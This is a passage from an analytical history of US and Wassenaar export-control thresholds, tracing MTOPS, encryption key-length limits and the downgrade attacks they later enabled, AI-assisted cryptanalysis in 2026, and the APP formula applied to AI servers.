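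GAO concluded that the US system was ineffective because it controlled individual machines, an outdated unit of control. Separately, GAO found that the metric, MTOPS, was outdated. MTOPS depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and left out the time it takes to fetch data from memory, the speed of internal data channels, and the way processors connect to one another. In December 1997 a group of government, industry and academic experts found that a computer's real performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two. They still thought the measure was good enough for a single processor, but by 2000 the experts GAO consulted did not.

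A better metric for single computers wouldn't have solved the clustering problem, since each machine would still have been below the limit. Officials also couldn't get a reliable rating for a cluster by multiplying one machine's MTOPS by the number of machines, because that would ignore the time the computers spend distributing work and exchanging results.

GAO also criticized the president's justification for the 28,000 level. His August 2000 report discussed clusters but did not mention that they had already passed the new limit. The act required the report to cover all military uses, and it covered 22. A government-commissioned study by Goodman and colleagues in 1998 had listed 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, including 47 that ran on machines between 20,000 and 28,000, the range affected by the change. The Defense agency responsible told GAO that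 it lacked the resources for its own review, so it used three of the study's ten categories. The study counted applications that Americans had run on such machines, and Goodman and colleagues warned that an application might also run on a slower one.

The next increase came within weeks. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) tripled the limit to 85,000 MTOPS and gave the clustering of personal computers as a reason. This was the first limit in the series to exceed the performance of the clusters that Commerce's advisers had described in 1999.

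### How much a cluster could replace

Some problems are hard to divide among linked computers. If each step of a calculation depends on the result of the one before, a hundred linked computers may take nearly as long as one. Linking computers may also help little when the parts of a problem have to exchange data constantly, since a network is much slower than the connections inside a single machine. Members of Commerce's advisory committee and a Defense official told GAO that clusters might also be impractical for battlefield systems, which need answers at once. If any such applications mattered to an adversary, a limit on individual computers could still hinder it.

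Officials at Los Alamos, another of the weapons laboratories, said that operating a cluster was harder than building one. Without a manufacturer's software to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data, people had to do this by hand. Livermore's analysts thought this was a smaller obstacle for China and India, where skilled labor was plentiful and cheap.

An October 2001 Defense Department study found that clusters didn't match the overall performance of the complete systems American companies sold, and concluded that foreign clusters did not justify lifting controls on every class of fast computer. GAO reported that two of the department's senior technology offices thought countries of concern could already build clusters above 190,000 MTOPS, which would make all the controls ineffective. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the technology security office disagreed.

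The State Department took the opposite view from the October study, maintaining in its July 2002 reply to GAO that nobody could effectively control high-performance computers any longer. It accepted that a few algorithms ran poorly on clusters, but argued that weapons designers don't need answers in real time, so a country without a 190,000 MTOPS machine could do the same work a little more slowly. Los Alamos and Livermore were themselves moving toward large clusters. The department added that some controlled countries might be among the best at writing the software.

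In 2000, GAO had cited clusters as evidence that the controls didn't work. In 2002 it objected to a higher limit partly because clusters were inferior and the new limit would let buyers avoid building them. The two positions are compatible if a control is worth having because it makes an adversary's work slower and more expensive. But that is a much weaker aim than keeping the capability out of reach, and judging whether a control achieves it requires an estimate of how much delay the control causes, which nobody had. The president's report of August 2000 acknowledged that a small number of applications still needed traditional computers, but didn't identify them.

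GAO and the State Department drew opposite conclusions even from the basic figures. Defense Department data showed that computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 percent of its own needs. GAO saw this as a reason to assess the danger before lifting controls on such machines. The State Department thought GAO should have asked what it implied for keeping any controls, since nearly everything the US military did was possible on computers already below the limit.

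### Alternatives to MTOPS

In a December 2000 report, GAO listed twelve ideas for repairing or replacing the system, along with the objections it had heard, but it didn't test any of the ideas.

One option was to require a license for any computer with eight or more processors, however fast they were. This threshold would not need revising as chips got faster. The Commerce Department's advisory committee objected that a processor count was no more accurate than MTOPS, and that computer specialists didn't agree on what a processor was. The rule would also need exceptions for machines with a single very powerful processor or an unusual design.

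Officials could benchmark each computer by timing it on a standard program. The committee suggested Linpack, which measures how fast a machine solves large systems of linear equations. The result would reflect memory and connections as well as clock rate. But it would also change with the operating system, and an exporter may not know which one the customer will install. Some industry representatives thought that companies would never agree on a benchmark and that designers would find ways around any test written into the rules.

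Two further proposals tied the limit to an index, so that it would rise automatically without a presidential report each time. Sandia National Laboratories, also a weapons laboratory, worked out a version based on sales. Every six months the Commerce Department would determine which American processors had gone into mass production, and the license level would be a multiple of one such processor's rating. A company would also have to sell perhaps 100 or 500 units of a new computer at home before it could ship that computer freely to tier 3. Experts doubted that the sales data would be reliable and that the government could keep up with the market. One official objected, more fundamentally, that the index had nothing to do with national security.

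The other index was the Top500, a list of the world's 500 most powerful computers that two universities had published twice a year since 1993. A computer would need a license if it was fast enough to make the list, or alternatively to rank in the top 250 or top 100. Supporters liked that the ranking used a public test and that one or two new chips wouldn't suddenly disrupt it. GAO recorded no objection specific to this proposal, but the objections to benchmarks apply because a benchmark determines the ranking. The official's objection to the sales index applies too, since a computer drops off the list when 500 others are faster, even though it is as useful for designing a warhead as before. Such an index keeps the number of controlled machines roughly constant, and would do so even if every computer an adversary needed had long since fallen below the cutoff. It solves the problem of the outdated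 level only if what matters is being ahead of others.

Under the existing rule, a computer with four processor slots and one processor counted as a one-processor machine, and the buyer could fill the other slots later with uncontrolled chips. GAO's sources suggested rating the computer by its attainable performance, as if all four slots were full. This would have closed the loophole that worried the Stanford team in 1995. However, a buyer could still install next-generation chips that the exporter hadn't foreseen, or link several computers after delivery. Critics also doubted that different people would rate the same machine the same way.

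Governments could control interconnects, the switches and interface cards that link computers into a cluster, instead of the computers themselves. This was the only one of these proposals that directly addressed the outdated unit of control, the individual computer. Government and industry specialists told GAO that controlling this equipment would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, because factories all over the world made it and sold it cheaply. Some of the fastest products were still controllable because they were proprietary and buyers depended on the manufacturer for support.

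A Defense Department official described a narrower approach of controlling computers by how quickly data moved between the processor and main memory. This would single out the traditional supercomputers from Cray, NEC and Fujitsu, which were best suited to problems that can't be split among linked computers. Industry experts estimated the whole market for these machines at about 300 a year, few enough to track. The approach was arguably the most promising idea on the list because it was based on what clusters could not do. But the department was still reviewing it and gave GAO no details.

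### A unit that outlived its critics

By 2001 MTOPS had few defenders. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, both called for dropping it that year. The institute also argued that no other parameter would work, because high-performance computing no longer came as a single product. Supporters of MTOPS mostly argued that an imperfect measure was better than none. In January 2001 President Clinton said he favored ending the controls altogether, for lack of a meaningful standard, but he kept them because the 1998 act required them.

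The act also limited what American diplomats could agree to. At the Wassenaar plenary in December 2001, the European Union proposed removing the MTOPS limit on computers, and Commerce later wrote that most members wanted computers off the list. The United States refused, partly because its own law specified MTOPS, and asked the others to raise the limit to 190,000 instead, which they did not do at that meeting. When the American license level rose to 190,000 a few months later, the Wassenaar threshold was still 28,000, and other members complained that the United States had acted alone. Commerce replied that its own list still had the Wassenaar figure and that the 190,000 level was only an exception to the license requirement, but GAO pointed out that exporters would notice no difference.

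Wassenaar's members agreed to a threshold of 190,000 MTOPS in December 2002. The United States had asked for the change but took another year to put it on its own list, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) records. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the computer provisions of the 1998 act. By 2004, most new desktop computers rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so a typical one would have been near or above the civilian limit of 7,000 that applied to China until August 1999.

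In 2002 the State Department told GAO that one proposed replacement for MTOPS, a measure in adjusted gigaflops (billions of floating-point operations per second), had the same problems and that Wassenaar's members would never accept it. In December 2005 the members adopted a fairly similar measure, APP. When President Trump delegated to the Secretary of Commerce the job of reporting to Congress under the act in June 2017, the act still set the level in MTOPS, eleven years after the regulators had stopped using the unit.

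## Key-length limits on cryptography, from 1992 to the present

While the US government kept raising its export limits on computer speed, it also limited the encryption that American companies could sell abroad. The performance parameter was key length, measured in bits.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. With a symmetric cipher, the sender and the recipient share one key, a string of ones and zeros. An eavesdropper who knows the cipher but not the key can try every possible key until one of them produces readable text, which cryptographers call brute-force search. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work:

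2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion keys

2⁵⁶ ≈ 72,000 trillion keys

2⁵⁶ / 2⁴⁰ = 2¹⁶ = 65,536

An exhaustive search finds the key, on average, after trying half the possible keys. The usual assumption in the 1990s was that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every 18 months. At that rate, an attacker with a fixed budget can search keys one bit longer every 18 months, so going from 40-bit to 56-bit keys takes 16 × 1.5 = 24 years.

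### Forty bits

For most of the Cold War, governments were almost the only buyers of encryption, and US law treated all of it as a munition. Every sale needed its own license naming the final customer. When academics began to publish work on cryptography in the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to discourage them. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study that Congress requested from the National Research Council, describes one attempt, in which an NSA employee unofficially warned an engineering society that a talk by Stanford researchers could violate export control laws. Stanford consulted its lawyers, and the talk went ahead.

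The NSA never gained control over research, but it kept its influence over exports. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) compares the government's first method of separating military from civilian encryption to sorting guns by caliber, where small guns have civilian uses and artillery has none. But a cipher that is good enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer is also good enough for a top-secret message. Key length was therefore a poor guide to military use from the beginning, though a much better guide to how hard the NSA would have to work to read a message.

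In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department made a deal with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of cryptographic software. Products could get quick export approval if they used RC2 or RC4, two of the company's trade-secret ciphers, with keys of no more than 40 bits. RSA keys in exportable products could be at most 512 bits. RSA is a public-key system, which lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key over an open line. Its keys have to be much longer than those of symmetric ciphers such as RC2 and RC4 because an attacker can exploit their mathematical structure instead of trying every value.

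Diffie and Landau doubt that 40-bit keys pleased either side. The keys were too short to protect a company's product plans from anyone who badly wanted them. But the NSA sifts through millions of messages and has to decide in a fraction of a second whether each one is worth recording, and even weak encryption prevents such quick decisions if enough people use it.

### The first public breaks

In July 1995 Hal Finney, an American programmer, posted a recording of a session he had encrypted with the export version of Netscape's web browser, and challenged others to decrypt it. Damien Doligez, a computer scientist in France, found the 40-bit key in eight days. Netscape replied that he had used about 120 workstations and two parallel supercomputers, and that decrypting this single message had taken roughly $10,000 worth of computing.

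Seven cryptographers and computer scientists soon showed how misleading that price was. In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) calculated how long the search would take with better hardware. Programmable chips were available to anyone for about $200 each, and custom chips cost about $10 each once the buyer had paid for the design.

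| Attacker's budget | Hardware | Average time, 40-bit key | Average time, 56-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | One programmable chip | 5 hours | 38 years |
| $10,000 | 25 programmable chips | 12 minutes | 556 days |
| $300,000 | Custom chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours |
| $10 million | Custom chips | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes |
| $300 million | Custom chips | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds |

The chip in the first row tests 30 million keys per second. An average search covers half of the 2⁴⁰ possible keys, so it takes 2³⁹ / 30,000,000 ≈ 18,300 seconds, or about five hours. If the owner keeps the chip busy for three years, finding each key costs eight cents.

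An ordinary PC was about a thousand times slower, so it would have needed seven months per key. Diffie and Landau say that a PC in 1992 needed only about a month, which looks too fast. But the speed of a single PC hardly mattered, because brute-force search is ideal for linked computers. Each machine can search its own share of the keys without exchanging data with the others, so doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the key.

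Blaze and colleagues recommended at least 75 bits for protection against the best-funded attackers of the day. To keep data secret for 20 years, they added about 14 bits, at one bit per 18 months, and recommended 90. Even encrypting with a 128-bit key took hardly more computing than with a 40-bit one.

RSA Data Security had an interest in showing that the limits were too low, and in January 1997 it offered prizes for breaking keys of various lengths. Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, won the 40-bit prize in three and a half hours with about 250 idle university workstations.

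### Fifty-six bits, with conditions

By then the government had begun to look for something other than key length to control. In 1993 it proposed an 80-bit cipher, built into a device called the Clipper chip, and planned for federal agencies to hold a copy of each device's key. The length of a key would be no obstacle to an official who had a copy, but few people bought the device.

The National Academies study, published in mid-1996, found that the benefits of widespread cryptography outweighed the drawbacks. Thirteen of the panel's sixteen experts had received security clearances, and many critics of the government had expected the panel to take the administration's side. The study recommended that products with the Data Encryption Standard (DES) "should be easily exportable." DES was the US government's 56-bit cipher for sensitive unclassified data and was by then nearly twenty years old.

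That autumn the administration offered to let companies export 56-bit DES products fairly freely during 1997 and 1998 if they promised to develop systems with key recovery, a new name for spare keys that the authorities could obtain. President Clinton also moved most encryption from the State Department's munitions controls to the Commerce Department. Commerce normally considers foreign availability, but his executive order set that aside on the grounds that exports could harm national security even if comparable products were available abroad.

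Meanwhile, brute-force searches were breaking DES. In June 1997 a group of volunteers, with tens of thousands of computers linked over the internet, found a 56-bit key after 96 days. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil liberties group, found another in 56 hours with a single machine that had cost less than $250,000. Its more than 1,500 custom chips together tested about 88 billion keys per second. At that rate a search of all the keys takes nine and a half days, so the average search takes nearly five. The foundation published the design as a book, partly because export rules restricted the same code in electronic form.

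The machine was about thirty times slower than Blaze and colleagues had predicted. Their figures imply an average of under four hours for that budget. But either speed was fast enough to make DES useless as protection against a company or a government.

The foundation broke 56-bit DES less than three years after Doligez broke a 40-bit key, whereas the 18-month rule implies a gap of 24 years. The rule holds only if the attacker's budget and type of machine stay the same. Doligez used idle computers, while the foundation paid for chips built only to test DES keys.

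In September 1998, two months after the foundation's demonstration, the administration dropped the key-recovery condition for products with keys of up to 56 bits. The timing suggests that the demonstration may have contributed to the decision. Diffie and Landau call the change "too little, too late" because customers had come to expect 128-bit keys.

That December the United States persuaded the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to adopt limits as well. Symmetric encryption remained free of control up to 56 bits, or 64 bits in mass-market products. The limit for RSA was 512 bits. The new limits tightened the international list, which had exempted mass-market software whatever its key length. The 64-bit limit was to last two years unless the members renewed it.

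| Date | Where | Encryption exempt from individual licenses |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | United States | 40-bit RC2 and RC4, after a quick review |
| January 1997 | United States | 56 bits, if the company promised key recovery |
| September 1998 (announced) | United States | 56 bits without the promise |
| December 1998 | Wassenaar | 56 bits, or 64 for mass-market products |
| January 2000 | United States | Retail products of any key length, after one review |
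| December 2000 | Wassenaar | Mass-market products of any key length |

### Why the United States gave up

Vice President Gore announced the end of the key-length policy on 16 September 1999. The new rules, which took effect on 14 January 2000, depended mainly on how a product was sold and who was buying it. Companies could export retail products, meaning those they sold widely and did not customize for each buyer, once the government had reviewed them or thirty days had passed without a response. Many other products could be sold to businesses but not to governments. Anyone who put free source code on the web only had to notify the Commerce Department.

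Faster search explains only a small part of this relaxation. Keeping the cost of breaking an exported key at its 1992 level would have required adding one bit every 18 months, which would have raised the limit from 40 bits to 44 by 1998. Officials raised it to 56, and sixteen months later it ceased to matter for most products.

A further increase in the permitted key length would not have settled the dispute either. A computer company that wanted to sell this year's model was content, for a while, with a limit slightly above that model's speed. But buyers of encryption wanted keys that nobody could break, and could have them at almost no extra cost. No key length could satisfy both these buyers and the NSA, which wanted keys it could break.

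Commerce was probably the main reason the administration loosened the controls. According to Diffie and Landau, the typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making a strong version for home and a weak one for export was expensive, and it showed foreign customers that they were getting the worse product. Many companies therefore sold the weak version everywhere, which suited the agencies that wanted to listen in but left Americans with poor security too. This became a bigger problem as shopping and banking moved onto the internet. In 1999 a bill to loosen the controls passed all five House committees with jurisdiction and was on its way to the House floor when Gore made his announcement. By changing the rules itself, the administration avoided a law that would have reduced its power to change them back.

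Foreign products made the limits harder to defend. In June 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong ciphers. The count did not measure sales or quality, but it undercut the claim that American limits were keeping foreigners from getting strong encryption.

In 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, a free email encryption program with keys far above the export limit, and it soon spread abroad. A federal grand jury investigation followed but was dropped without explanation. By then, MIT Press had published the source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government did not challenge the book.

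Export rules assumed that software was a finished product from an identifiable company. But an American could publish an open-source operating system without encryption, and programmers in other countries could add it. The finished product was an outdated unit of control, as was the individual computer, because buyers were linking computers into clusters.

The courts never gave a final ruling on the controls on source code. Daniel Bernstein, who began his case as a graduate student at Berkeley, argued that publishing the code of his cipher was free speech. A district court and then a federal appeals court agreed with him, but two weeks after Gore's announcement the appeals court withdrew its ruling to rehear the case with more judges. The rehearing never took place, because the government argued that the new rules had left nothing to decide. Diffie and Landau believe that officials feared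 a loss in the Supreme Court. If so, the lawsuit gave officials a reason to compromise but did not force them to.

Diffie and Landau add two pressures from inside the government. First, the military wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, which would have strong encryption only if companies could also export it. Second, officials had begun to justify the limits in public by pointing to terrorists, drug dealers and pedophiles. Police need to read the messages of particular suspects, usually with a court order, while the NSA intercepts messages in bulk. As the proposals shifted toward the needs of the police, the intelligence agencies lost interest in defending them.

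In June 2000 the European Union ended most encryption controls among its members and close partners, and the United States followed within weeks for the same countries.

### Export keys left in the software

Products designed around the old limits stayed in use. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two first agree on which ciphers to use. The protocol for this, first called SSL and later TLS, dates from the years of the 40-bit and 512-bit limits, so it included "export" options that met them. After 2000 hardly anyone needed these options, but many servers still accepted them.

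FREAK, which researchers announced in March 2015, exploited the 512-bit RSA option. The attacker sits between the browser and the server, for instance on a public wireless network, and alters the browser's opening request so that it asks for export-grade RSA. The server answers with a 512-bit key. A correctly written browser would refuse a key it had not requested, but Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) found in *A Messy State of the Union* that several widely used programs accepted it. The attacker then splits the key into its two prime factors and can read and change all traffic on the connection. Valenta and colleagues (2015), in *Factoring as a Service*, factored a 512-bit key in under four hours for $75 of rented computing. Many servers also kept the same export key until someone restarted them, so one factorization could work for days or weeks. University of Michigan researchers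 found that when the attack became public, 26.3 percent of all HTTPS servers accepted export RSA, as did 36.7 percent of servers with certificates that browsers trusted.

Logjam followed two months later. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) describes this attack on Diffie–Hellman, another way for two strangers to agree on a key. It too tricks the server into using a 512-bit export option, but the flaw was in the protocol, so even a correctly written browser was vulnerable. Each Diffie–Hellman exchange uses a large prime number, which need not be secret. After a week of computing on one such prime, the researchers could break any single connection that used it in about a minute. Of the million most popular web domains, 8.4 percent accepted the export option. Because 82 percent of the vulnerable servers shared one prime, a week of computing was enough to attack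 about 7 percent of the million.

*DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) describes the most indirect of the three attacks. It targets connections that use modern encryption and 2,048-bit RSA keys, through servers that still accept SSLv2, a 1995 version of the protocol. The attacker records about a thousand of these connections, sends altered copies of their encrypted keys to the server over SSLv2, and asks for a 40-bit export cipher. The server's replies depend on what the altered copy decrypts to, so each 40-bit key the attacker breaks reveals a little about the original key. The attack takes about 2⁵⁰ steps, roughly as much work as searching a thousand 40-bit keyspaces. The team completed an attack in under eight hours for $440.

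A website that had switched off the old protocol was still at risk if another machine, such as the company's mail server, used the same RSA key and accepted the old protocol. This reuse of keys is why the team found so many servers vulnerable: 33 percent of all HTTPS servers, and 22 percent of those with trusted certificates.

These percentages are of vulnerable servers, not actual attacks. The export rules were also not the only cause, since SSLv2 was badly designed in other ways and software maintainers had fifteen years to delete the options. But all three attacks relied on keys that were short because of a US export limit, and many of the vulnerable servers were American.

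### Thresholds that no longer bind

The 56-bit and 512-bit limits are still in force. The current Wassenaar list and the matching American entry, 5A002, cover symmetric encryption with keys longer than 56 bits, RSA and ordinary Diffie–Hellman above 512 bits, and elliptic-curve public-key systems above 112 bits.

Practically every product sold today exceeds these limits. Phones, web browsers and messaging apps typically use symmetric keys of 128 or 256 bits. Without exemptions, the entry would require a license for most of the world's consumer electronics. One note moves mass-market products to a different American entry, which requires a license for very few destinations. Another releases many products in which encryption only supports some other function. Published source code is largely outside the controls, and since March 2021 publishing it has required notifying the government only if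 the cryptography is nonstandard. An American license exception covers most of what remains, sometimes after a review.

The thresholds that still matter measure something other than key length. For example, American rules restrict the sale to many foreign governments of network equipment that can encrypt at least 250 megabits of traffic per second. Such equipment protects whole communication systems, which Diffie and Landau identify as the main target of American interception. The volume of traffic distinguishes a telephone company's switching center from a phone, even though both may use the same 256-bit cipher.

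A number can thus stay on a list for decades because it no longer constrains exporters. Removing the 56-bit threshold from the Wassenaar list would take a consensus of 42 governments, and few exporters would benefit. The threshold now works more like part of a definition than a boundary between weak and strong products on the market. It brings nearly all real encryption into the entry, and the exemptions determine what needs a license.

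The most recent addition to the entry, made in 2018, covers "post-quantum" cryptography and has no key-length threshold. A large enough quantum computer, which calculates with the states of quantum particles, could break RSA and Diffie–Hellman at any practical key length, so cryptographers have designed post-quantum systems based on other mathematical problems. Wassenaar's members defined the controlled systems by naming those problems, such as finding the shortest vector in a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions).

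### Shortcuts

Key length measures a cipher's strength only if brute-force search is the best attack. Otherwise it sets only an upper limit, and the true strength may be far lower. Blaze and colleagues point out that nobody can examine a cipher and establish that no faster attack exists. Their estimates assumed that none did, but they warned that cryptographers would call this assumption rash.

If a new attack needs F times less computing than the best earlier one, the key in effect loses log₂(F) bits of strength. An attack that is a thousand times faster removes about ten bits, as much as 15 years of hardware progress would at one doubling every 18 months.

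Several such improvements came in 2026, many of them from AI systems. Google DeepMind published two on 6 November, both against 1,024-bit RSA keys, which most users have already abandoned. WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026) reports that AI agents guided by human experts found both improvements.

One concerns digital signatures, which show that a software update or document comes from its supposed sender. Before signing, a device usually pads the message with fixed data to make forgery harder. DeepMind's team found that this padding gives no protection if an attacker can submit messages for signing and controls about half or more of the padded block. In a simulation, the agents' program matched the result of an earlier academic study with 3.5 times less computing. Forging a signature took less than a thousandth of the computing needed to crack the key. The strength of a key therefore depends on what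 the attacker is trying to do.

If the attacker controls only a short part of the block, forgery is harder. The team estimates that its new method for this case is about 1,600 times better than the best earlier one. That equals nearly 11 bits, or about 16 years of hardware progress, though the estimate is theoretical. The other finding reduces the work of cracking each additional 1,024-bit key by a factor of about 30 for an attacker who wants many keys of the same length.

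DeepMind considers keys of 2,048 bits and longer still secure. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) reported in September that a forgery technique practical at 1,024 bits also lowered the estimated security of 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys in some uses. These assessments are compatible because an attack can require much less computation than before and still be impractical.

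Ordinary factoring also advanced. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Stephen Weis used Anthropic's AI model Claude to adapt existing software to run on graphics processors, and factored an 896-bit RSA number in ten days. The job took about 30 years of processor time, so roughly 1,100 processors were running at once.

Newer designs have also lost strength. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that halves the effective key size of HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature system that was not yet in use. Halving the effective key size reduces the work of an attack to its square root, so an attack that used to take 2¹²⁸ steps would take 2⁶⁴.

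On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and gave no methods, so outsiders can't tell how many bits of strength any system has lost. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. Both companies nevertheless brought forward the move of their own systems to those standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

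The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and, in the statement's words, "have always existed," so any product that relies on the affected algorithms was weaker than its key length suggested from the day it went on sale. Its key length is unchanged, and an exporter who checks it against the 56-bit or 512-bit threshold gets the same answer as before. The list would still cover such a product even if the NSA could read everything it encrypts.

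## A new formula for computers and a stalled international list, 2005–2025

In December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to stop rating computers in MTOPS. They replaced the old formula, Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which is measured in weighted teraflops (WT). A teraflop is a trillion floating-point operations per second, and the weight depends on the type of processor. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) adopted APP for the United States on 24 April 2006 and explained in the same rule what was wrong with CTP.

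### Why officials dropped CTP

In 2004 the Defense and Energy Departments assessed which computers the US government itself needed and how those computers performed on benchmark tests. The departments identified expensive systems built to order from proprietary parts as a class that seemed both worth controlling and possible to control. CTP didn't distinguish these systems well from those made of cheap, mass-produced processors.

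Vector supercomputers were the clearest case. CTP arguably understated what they could do compared with large collections of ordinary processors. A vector instruction performs the same calculation on a whole column of numbers, whereas an ordinary processor handles one or a few at a time. Vector processors therefore suit simulations of weather, airflow or explosions, which repeat the same arithmetic at millions of points.

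CTP also counted arithmetic on short numbers, such as 16-bit ones. By 2005 even cheap processors had built-in instructions for this, mainly to handle sound and video. Scientific simulations mostly need 64-bit numbers, because rounding errors can build up over billions of steps. The bureau estimated that counting short operations overstated a computer's scientific capability by as much as a factor of two, and officials decided to leave them out.

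They had also considered adding memory or connection speed to the formula, as critics of MTOPS had suggested. But such formulas raised problems of definition or required even more confidential data from manufacturers than CTP did.

### The APP formula

The exporter starts with each processor's rate of 64-bit arithmetic:

R = FPO × F,

where FPO is the largest number of 64-bit additions and multiplications that the processor can perform in one clock cycle, and F is the number of cycles per second. A processor that can't do 64-bit arithmetic gets an R of zero. The exporter then multiplies each rate by a weight and adds the results:

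APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ.

The weight W is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. A vector processor must have at least two units for vector arithmetic and at least eight registers (small internal stores) that each hold 64 or more numbers.

Suppose an ordinary processor runs at 3 gigahertz and performs four 64-bit operations per cycle, which was plausible in 2006. Its R is 12 billion operations per second, or 0.012 teraflops, so its APP is 0.3 × 0.012 = 0.0036 WT. A vector processor of the same speed rates 0.0108 WT. Wassenaar's members set the threshold at 0.75 WT, so a computer needed 209 of the ordinary processors to exceed it, but only 70 of the vector processors. In unweighted speed, the limits were:

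vector machines: 0.75 / 0.9 ≈ 0.83 teraflops

all other machines: 0.75 / 0.3 = 2.5 teraflops

In 2006 exporters had to add together the performance of multiple processors only if the processors shared memory or if specially designed hardware connected them. Each computer on an ordinary network kept its own rating, as under CTP.

The formula gives vector machines a weight of 0.9 and other machines 0.3. The bureau described 0.3 as a rough approximation of how other machines had performed, relative to vector machines, over a range of applications. That approximation reflected the computers of the time, but the weights had no expiry date and have not changed, although few manufacturers now make vector supercomputers. Ordinary processors have also gained instructions for handling short vectors, or columns of numbers, which blurs the distinction. By 2016 officials had to rewrite a related entry,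 on know-how for designing processors, to separate these short vectors from the long ones in traditional supercomputers.

### From 0.75 to 70 WT

Officials based the 0.75 WT limit partly on what the US government bought and used, and partly on what China had already built. They treated Chinese clusters on the Top500 list, which were made of ordinary parts, as evidence of foreign availability. The new limit was looser than the old one, since every computer at or below 190,000 MTOPS was also below 0.75 WT. The bureau expected license applications for high-performance computers to fall by about 90 percent, or six applications, over the next six months.

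The members have since raised the threshold several times.

| Threshold | Wassenaar decision | In force in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 WT | December 2005 | April 2006 |
| 1.5 WT | December 2009 | 2011 |
| 3.0 WT | December 2011 | July 2012 |
| 8.0 WT | between 2012 and 2014 | by 2016 |
| 12.5 WT | December 2015 | September 2016 |
| 70 WT | after 2015 | by 2025 |

Between the decisions of December 2005 and December 2015 the threshold rose 16.7-fold. The doubling time was

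log₂(16.7) ≈ 4.06, and 120 months / 4.06 ≈ 30 months.

The rise from 0.75 to 70 WT over the twenty years to December 2025 was 93-fold, or one doubling about every 37 months. This was much slower than the rise in the American license level for China and Russia, which doubled about every 15 months between 1996 and 2002.

The 1998 act requiring the president to justify each increase to Congress still applied, and it could cause long delays. Wassenaar's members agreed to the first increase in December 2009, but the president did not send the report to Congress until 7 February 2011, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The United States adopted the next increase in its own rules seven months after the members agreed to it.

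The reasoning was much the same as in the MTOPS years. The members doubled the level to 3.0 WT because it was becoming outdated. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2012) noted that two leading manufacturers had announced eight-core processors in 2010 and that computer makers were now using them. More cores and slightly faster clocks would raise a computer's rating without any change in its overall design.

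Controls that name a feature rather than a numerical threshold can also go out of date. The same rule dropped a control on computers "designed or modified for 'fault tolerance'", meaning that they keep working when a part fails. Fault tolerance had once been a specialty of military aerospace and telephone networks, but by 2012 it was commonplace.

A separate threshold applies to the software and know-how for designing and producing computers, and it rose much faster than the threshold for finished computers. The members set it at 0.04 WT in 2005, based on the chips that manufacturers projected they would be producing by the end of 2007. The bureau's example was a 4-gigahertz Itanium, the Intel processor behind the failed forecast of 2002, but Intel never sold one anywhere near that fast. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) raised the threshold from 0.60 to 1.0 WT, and the Bureau of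 Industry and Security (2016) raised it to 6.0, 150 times the level set about ten years earlier. The threshold for finished computers was 19 times the one for software and know-how in 2006, but only about twice as high by late 2016.

Officials also changed what counts as a single computer. In 2012 they clarified that an exporter has to add up all the processors and accelerators that work simultaneously on the same chip, including graphics processors used for general computing. In 2015 they stopped requiring exporters to add up processors that are connected by specially designed hardware but don't share memory. The bureau said this focused the control on the more capable shared-memory systems, but in 2006 it had named proprietary clusters, along with vector machines, as the systems of greatest national security significance. After 2015 an exporter rated each shared-memory part of such a cluster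 separately, however fast the connections between the parts, which moved the list further from the way people build the largest computers.

### Rating an AI server

Because APP ignores short numbers, it leaves out the operations that give AI chips most of their speed, a consequence that nobody mentioned in 2006. Training and running a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, consists mostly of multiplying and adding enormous quantities of numbers. Small rounding errors usually do little harm, so 16-bit or even shorter numbers are precise enough. Circuits for short numbers also need much less space and power than circuits for 64-bit numbers, so a chip can hold many more of these smaller circuits.

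Nvidia's HGX B300, which came out in 2025, is the core of a server with eight graphics processing units (GPUs). Nvidia's published specifications list 10 teraflops of 64-bit arithmetic for all eight together. The GPUs process numbers in groups of 32, too few for the vector definition, so the 0.3 weight applies:

APP = 0.3 × 10 = 3 WT.

That is about 4 percent of the 70 WT threshold. The server also has ordinary processors, but they add only a few WT.

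Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has far more 64-bit capacity. The company lists 67 teraflops per GPU when the chip uses its matrix units, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers. If its eight GPUs count as sharing memory, the server rates

APP = 0.3 × 8 × 67 ≈ 161 WT,

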